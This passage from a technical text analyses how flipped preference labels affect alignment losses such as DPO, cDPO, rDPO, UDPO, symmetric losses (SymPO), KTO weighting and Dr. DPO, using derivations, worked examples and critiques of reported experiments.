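To measure how much extra comparisons help in practice, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to select the best of up to 8,192 responses, and scored the selected response with the 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain each reward model achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, going from 270,000 to about 12 million comparisons would add as much gain as going from 10,000 to 270,000.

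The curve had much the same shape when a third of the labels were contrary, so more data kept helping. The fit was somewhat looser, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need larger samples to show the pattern clearly. Their noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the experiment did not include label flips added on top of it.

One-sided bias does not shrink with more data. The favoured model in the earlier example wins 60% of its recorded comparisons however many are collected, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

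## Correcting the loss for a known rate of flipped labels

If developers know the flip rate ε and can assume it is the same for every label, they can build it into the DPO loss. The two standard methods, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), change the loss in opposite directions.

Let m be the margin of a pair in the order the label gives, and L(m) = −log σ(m) the DPO loss. Reversing the label changes the margin to −m, and the loss rises by exactly the margin:

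L(−m) = L(m) + m.

### cDPO: a softer label

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in a note in 2023. It splits each label into a vote of 1 − ε for the recorded order and a vote of ε for the reverse:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = L(m) + εm.

Classifier training has long used the same technique, called label smoothing, to prevent overconfidence. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which applies cDPO to reasoning models, describes it as setting the target probability of the recorded label to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the target is 80%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. Above that margin, the added term εm rises faster than the DPO loss falls, so training pushes the margin back down.

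Chowdhury and colleagues show how cDPO relates to the exact likelihood. If labels are flipped at rate ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the maximum-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of this. Christiano and colleagues had used a loss of this kind to allow for random answers. cDPO averages log σ(m) and log σ(−m) with the same weights, instead of taking the logarithm of the average, so its loss is an upper bound on the exact one. At large margins, the exact loss keeps falling towards a floor, while the cDPO loss starts to rise.

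### rDPO: subtracting the reversed loss

rDPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

Its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To prove this, let m be the margin in the true order. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average is

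[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)) + ε((1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m))] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m).

The L(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0.313 − 0.333 = −0.020, and a flipped label has a loss of 1.313 + 0.333 = 1.647. The average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the clean loss.

The correction makes individual losses more variable. On this pair, flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for plain DPO. For a margin m and flip rate ε, the corrected loss has a standard deviation from flips of |m| × √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε), or 2.4|m| at a flip rate of 40%.

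The next table gives the weight of a pair for ε = 0.2. A negative weight means that training reduces the margin.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

rDPO gives every label more weight than DPO does, including the wrong ones. The extra weight, ε/(1 − 2ε), is the same for all pairs, and it helps because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. Suppose the data contain five copies of a pair with a true margin of 4, and one copy is reversed, so ε = 0.2. Under DPO, the four correct copies raise the margin with a total weight of 0.07, while the reversed copy lowers it with a weight of 0.98. Under rDPO, these weights become 1.41 and 1.32. The difference of 0.09 equals the total weight DPO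 would give five correct labels.

### Where each loss settles

Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but 20% of the labels are flipped. The first margin column shows the value at which each loss is lowest on average over many labels. The second shows the value at which it is lowest if the pair has only one label, right or wrong, and the model memorises that label.

| Loss | Many labels | One memorised label |
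|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | no limit |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| IPO | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| rDPO | no limit | no limit |

When the preference is certain, clean labels would push DPO's margin up without limit. rDPO reproduces this result from flipped labels, and the other losses fall short of it. cDPO falls further short than DPO because it softens labels that the flips have already softened. Its share of votes for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives a margin of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The second column shows that cDPO keeps a memorised label from driving the margin ever higher, but it does not undo the average effect of flips.

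IPO is a special case because, with its squared loss, flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks all the average targets by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their construction also works for other losses. Applying it to IPO raises the target for each label from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 at a flip rate of 20%. The corrected loss is ordinary IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so a developer who tunes β on validation data may correct for the flips without knowing it.

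No single change of β can correct DPO for flipped labels, because flips shrink the log-odds of strong preferences by a larger proportion than those of weaker ones. If 20% of labels are flipped, the log-odds of a true 70% preference fall from 0.85 to 0.49, which is 58% of the true value. For a true 95% preference, they fall from 2.94 to 1.21, which is 41% of the true value.

### When random flips do harm

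If a share p of people prefer A, the share of recorded labels that favour A is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

For any flip rate ε below one half, the probability of seeing a response labeled as preferred is above 50% exactly when its true probability p is. With unlimited labels for a pair, uncorrected DPO therefore ranks the two responses correctly, but with too small a margin.

That argument covers only pairs that people have compared directly. Suppose 99.9% of people prefer A to C, 95% prefer B to D and 95% prefer D to C, and no one has compared A with B. With C's score set to 0, the true scores are 6.9 for A and 5.9 for B. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded preferences are 80%, 77% and 77%, with log-odds of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2. DPO can fit all three exactly, but it then scores A at 1.4 and B at 2.4, which reverses their true order. More labels for these three pairs would not change this,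 whereas rDPO would recover the true scores.

With few labels, chance can reverse the apparent preference between two answers. If everyone prefers A and the flip rate is 20%, a single label is wrong one time in five, and the majority of three labels is wrong about one time in ten. rDPO can't correct a single wrong label because it relies on averaging. It helps when the model learns something common to many pairs, such as a preference for polite answers, but not when the model memorises each pair separately.

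Uneven noise can make both methods fail, even with unlimited data. Suppose 55% of people prefer the shorter answer. If a fifth of their labels are flipped and everyone else's are correct, only 44% of the recorded labels favour the shorter answer. A single ε cannot describe errors that go in only one direction. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) allows for some unevenness by multiplying each pair's rDPO loss by a small model's confidence in the label.

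### A loss with no floor

Unlike DPO's loss on a pair, which is never below zero, rDPO's has no lower bound, because the term −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling as the margin m grows. With ε = 0.2, rDPO's loss is −1.3 at a margin of 4 and −3.3 at a margin of 10. A model that can memorise its training labels can therefore keep lowering the average loss by enlarging its margins, including those on flipped pairs. DPO's margins can also grow without limit, but its weight on a pair falls to 0.02 by a margin of 4, while rDPO's never falls below 0.33 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.4, rDPO's minimum weight is 2, four times DPO's starting weight.

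Repeated labels do not always prevent the loss from falling without limit. If ten labels for a pair split seven to three, rDPO with ε = 0.2 settles at a predicted probability of 83%. If they split nine to one, only 10% of the labels are in the minority, which is below the assumed flip rate of 20%, and the loss falls without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded parameters. In practice a developer has to prevent it by other means, such as ending training early.

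The exact likelihood loss has a floor. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* derives it by a different route and calls it Unbiased DPO (UDPO):

UDPO loss = −log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss but did not use it because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. But training depends on where a loss is lowest, and with the right ε and unlimited data, this loss and rDPO are lowest at the same margins.

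With ε = 0.2, the UDPO loss stays between 0 and 1.39. Its weight peaks at one third, near a margin of −0.7, and falls on both sides. UDPO therefore saturates like KTO, which helps when labels are wrong but hurts on correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

### What the error bound covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's estimate approaches the best model as data accumulate. For the simplest class of models they consider, the error in the parameters is at most about

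C / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons, C a constant and γ the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins the model can reach. Flips multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, keeping the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons:

| Flip rate | Factor on the error bound | Comparisons needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
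|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 15,600 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 27,800 |
| 40% | 5 | 250,000 |

The theorem assumes that true preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the reference model generated the responses, and that every label has the same known flip rate. It also assumes a log-linear model class, which for a language model means training only the last layer. The responses must vary in every direction the parameters can represent, since otherwise the data could not determine some parameters. For full neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove.

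The constant γ makes the bound useless for planning a dataset. The required number of comparisons grows with 1/γ², and γ is about 1/22,000 if margins can reach 10. The ratios in the table are therefore more informative than the formula's absolute figures. The theorem also does not prove that rDPO is better than plain DPO, because there is no corresponding result for plain DPO on flipped labels.

### The experiments of 2024

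Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, received the first 20 tokens of an IMDb review and had to continue it favourably. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. The model wrote four continuations for each opening, which gave six pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and then trained on 10,000 pairs.

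After 1,000 training steps, rDPO's reviews had an average reward of 0.99, equal to DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, SLiC 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The low scores of cDPO and IPO fit the formulas, which give target average margins of only 0.08 for cDPO and 0.1 for IPO at a flip rate of 40%. When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the robust loss reached 0.94, the conservative loss 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78.

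The test suited rDPO unusually well. The flips were random, with a constant and known rate. Sentiment alone decided every comparison, so the model could average out errors across pairs. The reward also doesn't show how far a model has strayed from ordinary prose. A model that moves further towards effusive praise scores higher, and at ε = 0.4 rDPO starts with five times DPO's weight on each pair.

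The second test used HH-RLHF without added flips. The researchers tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, found that 0.1 worked best, and also used that value for cDPO. An automatic judge compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows the percentage improvement over the starting model in how often the judge preferred the model's answer.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
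|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

rDPO's lead is modest on the smaller model, and Chowdhury and colleagues report no margins of error. They also chose ε by rDPO's performance, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage.

### Later tests

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* has the most useful later comparison. It covers two newer models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries, with a hyperparameter search for every method. GPT-5 compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting models. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset.

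| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77 | 70 | 60 |
| cDPO | 74 | 68 | 60 |
| IPO | 81 | 79 | 70 |
| rDPO | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| UDPO | 86 | 85 | 77 |

rDPO's lead over DPO doubles, from about 7.5 points without added flips to 15 at 40%, as one would expect from a correction for flips. The original labels contain errors too, which may explain part of the lead without added flips. But that lead is about 3 points on HH-RLHF and 12 on the summaries, so something other than label errors may also contribute, such as rDPO's larger weights. cDPO gains nothing over DPO at any noise level. IPO, which needs no estimate of ε, keeps up with rDPO at 20% and falls behind at 40%.

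On UltraFeedback, with 8-billion-parameter models and no extra labels flipped, IPO and rDPO scored within a point of each other. rDPO scored 72.1% to DPO's 65.4% on Llama 3.1, but only 58.3% to 56.3% on Qwen3. The correction helped separate reward models less. The robust loss improved on the ordinary one by an average of 0.2 points with Llama and 2 points with Qwen across noise levels on HH-RLHF and the summaries.

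Some published comparisons with "rDPO" may not use this loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the rDPO formula with a plus sign instead of a minus and without the division, which makes it cDPO. In *PLC-DPO*, the win rate of a method labelled rDPO against DPO trained on clean labels falls from 49% to 27% as the share of added flips rises from 5% to 30%. But in its experiments, the paper cites work on controlling response length as the source of this baseline and gives no value of ε, so the result is weak evidence against the method of Chowdhury and colleagues.

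### Choosing ε

Nobody knows ε in real data. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune, and their value of 0.1 has become the usual choice. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training tool, gives 0.1 as a typical value for the robust loss and allows values from 0 up to 0.5. The default is 0, so a developer who selects the robust loss without setting ε gets ordinary DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation noise.

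Tuning can work even when the validation labels contain flips. If labels are flipped at random at a constant rate of 20%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74% on them, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68%. The better model still scores higher, but detecting the smaller gap takes more data. However, accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it can't show whether the margins are too large.

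That matters because a wrong ε mainly distorts the size of the margins. If a share s of the recorded labels favours A, both rDPO and UDPO settle at a predicted probability of (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for A. If this value reaches 1, they do not settle at any finite margin. The table applies the formula to data with a true flip rate of 10%.

| Assumed ε | Prediction when 70% prefer A | Prediction when 90% prefer A |
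|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 77% | no finite margin |
| 0.3 | 90% | no finite margin |

Too low a value leaves some of the flips uncorrected. Too high a value treats minority tastes as mistakes.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* nevertheless recommends assuming a flip rate that is too high rather than too low. It proves that UDPO still reaches the right solution when the assumed rate is above the true one. If the true rate varies between prompts, the result holds as long as the assumed rate is at least the highest for any prompt. The proof assumes that, apart from flipped labels, everyone agrees about every pair, so that an unlimited margin is correct. Under the same assumption and with unlimited data, rDPO's margins also grow in the right direction, although the paper says that rDPO lacks UDPO's tolerance.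 The practical difference is that UDPO's weight shrinks as the margins grow.

Disagreement between annotators does not determine ε, because some of it reflects real differences in preference. If 66% of the labels for a pair favour A, the true preference for A could be 66% with no flips, 70% with a flip rate of 10%, or 77% with a flip rate of 20%. More labels for the same pair would not distinguish these cases, so methods that learn ε from the data need further assumptions.

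## Symmetric losses, and why loss-averse weights weaken them

A symmetric loss works without an estimate of the flip rate because random flips don't change which model has the lowest average loss. They only scale down the average and add a constant.

### The condition and its one-line proof

A loss ℓ is symmetric if its values for a margin m and for the reversed margin always have the same sum:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K.

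If random flips reverse a share ε of the labels, the average loss on a pair with true margin m is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε (K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK.

For any ε below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so whichever of two models has the lower loss on clean labels also has the lower average loss on flipped labels, regardless of model size.

The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), and the ramp loss are both symmetric. The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1, and is constant outside that range. Each cell in this table is the sum of the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse.

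| Margin | Logistic (DPO) | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386 | 0.500 + 0.500 = 1 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 + 0.974 = 1.448 | 0.378 + 0.622 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 + 2.127 = 2.254 | 0.119 + 0.881 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 + 4.018 = 4.036 | 0.018 + 0.982 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. For DPO's logistic loss L, the split is

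L(m) = −m/2 + [L(m) + L(−m)]/2.

The first term rewards a large margin in the direction of the label. The second is the same for either label and pulls the margin towards zero. Flipped labels multiply the average of the first term by 1 − 2ε and don't change the second, so DPO's margins come out too small. rDPO compensates by dividing the first term by 1 − 2ε, while cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2ε a second time. In a symmetric loss the second term is constant, so no correction is needed.

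### When a loss needs to be symmetric

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that only symmetric losses rank all predictors, including randomised ones, in the same order at every flip rate. Getting the signs right is a weaker demand. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every example separately, the logistic loss also survives random flips.

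It can fail when the model is restricted. The standard example, by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, has three points in the plane that all belong to the same class, with half the data on one of them. A straight line through the origin can classify all three correctly. But when some labels are flipped, training with the logistic loss, or any similar convex loss, can produce a line that misclassifies the point with half the data, so the classifier does no better than guessing. For any flip rate above zero, some placement of the points has this effect.

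Symmetry also protects against wrong labels in a way that bounding the loss alone does not. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, trained small networks on 1,000 examples, with 35% of the positive labels and 45% of the negative ones wrong. Averaged over four datasets, balanced accuracy was 89% with the sigmoid loss and 77% with the logistic loss. It was 76% with the savage loss, which is bounded like the sigmoid but not symmetric.

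### SymPO and one-sided errors

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) brought these losses to preference learning in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a sigmoid or ramp loss on the same margin.

The analysis is also meant to cover one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. In ordinary classification, a symmetric loss is not robust to unequal error rates in the two classes unless training reweights the classes. With pairs, however, exchanging the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, so the loss stays the same. The choice of which response comes first is therefore arbitrary.

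Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs and annotators never mislabel those, but mislabel half of the other 20%. If we shuffle the order within each pair at random, each position holds the better response half the time, and the error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% whichever position holds it. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise at this average rate.

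The conclusion holds for annotators who tend to pick whichever answer they read first, provided the answers appeared in random order, because every pair then has the same chance of error. It does not hold in general for annotators who favour a model or a style. Shuffling equalises the average error rates of the two positions, but a pair whose better response comes from the disfavoured model still has a 50% error rate.

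The earlier example about answer length is a counterexample. In it, 55% of people prefer the shorter answer, and corruption flips a fifth of their labels and nobody else's. The equivalent symmetric rate would be 0.55 × 0.2 = 11%, which would leave the shorter answer with 54% of the recorded labels. It actually gets 44%, so a symmetric loss trains the model to rank the longer one higher.

A weaker guarantee does apply to errors that vary from pair to pair. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, extend a result by Aritra Ghosh and colleagues to show that, with a symmetric loss and unlimited data,

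clean loss of the learned model ≤ lowest possible clean loss / (1 − 2 × highest flip rate).

If some model can order every pair with zero loss, and every flip rate is below one half, training on the flipped labels still finds a model with zero loss. Bias towards one source is then harmless, but only because there is no honest disagreement. In the example about length, the lowest possible ramp loss is 0.45 and the highest flip rate is 20%, so the bound is 0.75. This doesn't rule out the wrong order, which has a loss of 0.55.

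### Why the right order is enough to improve

A symmetric loss recovers the order of the responses but not the sizes of their rewards. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the order alone is enough to improve on the reference model. Let w be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance of the reward and w under the reference model. If better responses always get larger factors, probability moves from worse responses to better ones, and this covariance is positive.

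For example, suppose the reference model writes three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.70. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.6, 1.2 and 1.7 raises it to 1.04. Multiplying them instead by 0.98, 1.01 and 1.035, which have the same order, raises it only to 0.717. The improvement that the theorem guarantees may therefore be negligible.

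It also assumes unlimited data, majority preferences that agree with a single true reward (so no cycles), and some chance of comparing any two responses directly. Any real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write, so in practice the guarantee depends on how well the model generalises from the pairs people compared.

### What the experiments found

Nishimori and colleagues first tested SymPO on images of handwritten digits, using each image's digit as its reward. They drew labels for 10,000 pairs from the Bradley-Terry formula, then flipped some at random. They trained a small network for 100 passes and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher. The table gives this accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

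| Added flips | Logistic | Hinge | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

The logistic results look like memorisation. If all digits are equally common, the Bradley-Terry formula alone produces labels that favour the smaller digit about 9% of the time. The share of training labels that favour the larger digit is therefore 91% without flips and 83%, 75%, 67% and 58% at the four flip rates. The logistic loss's accuracy stays within about 2 points of these figures, as it would if the network had memorised every label and judged each new pair by the most similar training pair. The ramp and sigmoid losses did much better because a pair that contradicts what the network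 has learned from the rest stops influencing training.

The second test used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, trained for one pass on 20,000 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
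| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The gains are far smaller than on the digits. With a single pass through the data, the model has less opportunity to memorise wrong labels. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points with 40% flips, so more than half of the lead at 40% was present without added noise. ROPO, which mixes logistic and sigmoid terms, did about as well as the sigmoid loss at low noise and slightly worse at 40%.

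The comparison has other weaknesses. The ten repetitions behind each figure generated new answers without retraining the models, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. All methods also used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that rate for KTO, whose loss saturates as the sigmoid loss does, but give 5 × 10⁻⁷ as DPO's default for models with 8 billion parameters. The shared rate may therefore have favoured the sigmoid loss.

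rDPO scored almost the same as DPO in these tests, even with the true flip rate supplied. But the paper's formula for rDPO adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which turns it into a rescaled cDPO. The printed cDPO formula has its two weights swapped and would train the model backwards on clean labels, yet cDPO scored 84.3% there, so the code cannot have matched that formula. The results are poor evidence on whether SymPO beats a correctly implemented rDPO.

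### The price of symmetry

A symmetric loss cannot be both convex and bounded below unless it is constant. If ℓ(m) is convex, so is ℓ(−m), which equals K − ℓ(m). Then ℓ is also concave, so it must be a straight line, and a sloped line has no lower bound. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed such a line, the unhinged loss 1 − m, which gives every pair the same weight, however large the margin.

Symmetry protects against random flips, but it doesn't stop a model from enlarging its margins without limit. The unhinged loss worked well in the small networks of Charoenphakdee and colleagues but often failed in deeper ones, and on the digits it was the worst loss when there were no added flips. The straight-line version of KTO, which did badly on BBH, also has an unhinged loss.

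The sigmoid and ramp losses are bounded below but not convex, so training can stall at a poor solution. Their gradients also vanish on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. At a margin of −4, the weight is 0.98 under the logistic loss and 0.018 under the sigmoid. The ramp's weight is zero below a margin of −1, so with β = 0.1 a pair gets no update once its log-ratio gap is more than 10 nats in the wrong direction. As with KTO, these small weights help if the label is wrong but hurt if the label is correct and the pair is difficult.

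Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe the same problem in image classification, where the multi-class counterpart of the sigmoid loss trains slowly and often underfits. To address this, they mix that loss with the unhinged loss, which is linear and keeps some gradient on difficult examples. A weighted sum of symmetric losses is still symmetric.

Symmetric losses also discard the sizes of the rewards, which affects training. When 60% of people prefer A in a pair, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the ramp loss is lowest at any margin of 1 or more, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. A slight preference can therefore move the model as far as a near-unanimous one, and β no longer balances the reward against the distance from the reference model.

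In the earlier example with four responses, nobody had compared A with B, but rDPO recovered their order from the sizes of the other preferences. The sigmoid loss can't do this. If C scores 0 and no score can exceed 10, it gives both A and B a score of 10, with or without flipped labels.

Training with a symmetric loss still needs more comparisons when some labels are flipped, whether or not the flip rate ε is known. At a flip rate of 40%, the average gradient from a pair is a fifth of what it would be with clean labels.

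### What flips do to KTO's two weights

KTO's loss is symmetric when its two weights are equal. Write u for β(r − z0), and hold z0 fixed, as KTO does when it computes an update. A response costs λ_D(1 − σ(u)) if its label is desirable and λ_U σ(u) if it is undesirable. The two costs sum to

λ_D + (λ_U − λ_D) σ(u),

which is constant only if λ_U = λ_D. The default version of KTO therefore has the protection of a symmetric loss, and loss aversion removes it.

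Neither Ethayarajh and colleagues nor Nishimori and colleagues work out the effect of flips on unequal weights in general. The following calculation is not taken from either paper. Suppose flips reverse desirable and undesirable labels at the same rate ε. The average loss on a response that is truly desirable is

(1 − ε) λ_D (1 − σ(u)) + ε λ_U σ(u) = [(1 − ε)λ_D − ελ_U] (1 − σ(u)) + ελ_U.

Apart from the constant, this is the clean loss with a different weight. The same steps for a truly undesirable response give the second effective weight:

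desirable: (1 − ε)λ_D − ελ_U,

undesirable: (1 − ε)λ_U − ελ_D.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use the same expressions in their proof about contradictory labels, with the minority share in place of ε, but then set the weights equal. The next table compares equal weights with the human loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25.

| Flip rate | Both effective weights, λ_D = λ_U = 1 | Desirable, λ_D = 1, λ_U = 2.25 | Undesirable, λ_D = 1, λ_U = 2.25 |
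|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.93 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.95 |

Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the sum of the weights by 1 − 2ε but leaves their difference unchanged, so the difference grows relative to the sum as noise rises. At a 20% flip rate, a loss-aversion ratio of 2.25 acts like one of 4.6. Above a rate of λ_D/(λ_D + λ_U), here about 31%, the effective desirable weight is negative. Training then lowers the probability of good and bad responses alike and shifts it to text that nobody has rated. This happens even though the loss is bounded, so saturation alone does not prevent it.

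Extra weight on gains has the same effect in the other direction. With λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1, the average push on undesirable responses is zero at a 40% flip rate, and at higher rates training pushes these responses up. This amplification may partly explain why both ends of the λ_D sweep did badly on GSM8K and BBH, but that experiment did not vary the noise.

Unequal weights are safe when they exactly offset unequal class counts. Let n_D and n_U be the true numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, and N_D and N_U the numbers recorded after flips. Balancing on the recorded counts means setting λ_D and λ_U in proportion to N_U and N_D. The effective desirable weight is then proportional to

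(1 − ε)N_U − εN_D = (1 − 2ε)n_U,

and the undesirable weight, by the same algebra, to (1 − 2ε)n_D. Multiplied by their true counts, the two classes have equal total weight, just as if someone had balanced the clean data. This is a case of a theorem that van Rooyen and colleagues and Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove for every symmetric loss. It holds even if flips are more common in one class, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1 and depend on nothing but the class.

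Suppose a dataset has 1,000 desirable and 9,000 undesirable responses, and 20% of the labels in each class are flipped. It then has 2,600 responses labelled desirable and 7,400 labelled undesirable, so balancing them with λ_U = 1 requires λ_D = 2.85. The effective weights are 2.08 for truly desirable responses and 0.23 for truly undesirable ones, a ratio of 9 to 1, which exactly offsets the true counts.

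The recommended range for KTO, however, allows desirable examples up to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. At a ratio of 4 to 3 on the recorded counts, the true ratio in this example is 7.7 to 1. At the upper limit of 1.5, λ_D is 4.27. Training then raises the likelihood of the 1,800 bad responses wrongly labelled desirable with a total weight of 7,685, which is more than the 7,200 with which it lowers the likelihood of the correctly labelled ones. If bad responses are equally far from the reference point, training at this setting makes them more likely on average.

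## Weighting, filtering and relabelling doubtful pairs

Some methods handle doubtful labels pair by pair, by lowering the pair's weight, dropping the pair or training on the reverse order. The evidence against a label is nearly always a negative margin, meaning that the model being trained ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

### Dr. DPO and the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation prepares a model for data that may differ from the training sample. It minimises the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the sample, with a limit or penalty on how uneven the weights become. This reweighting gives the most weight to the examples with the highest loss. That is the wrong response to flipped labels, because a flipped pair has a high loss once the model has learned the correct order.

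Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present their method, Dr. DPO, as training of this kind, but its formula does the opposite:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)).

Here m is the margin and β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. The gradient multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. Since σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, high-loss pairs get less weight. The derivation maximises log-likelihood over possible reweightings, which gives the most favourable case, although Wu and colleagues call the result a worst-case distribution. In their illustration, a clean pair gets a weight of about 2 and a flipped pair about 0.

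Suppose a batch has four correct pairs at a margin of 2 and one flipped pair at −2. The table compares the gradient from the four correct pairs with the gradient from the flipped one.

| Rule | Four correct pairs | One flipped pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| True worst case, same β′ | 0.21 | 2.86 |

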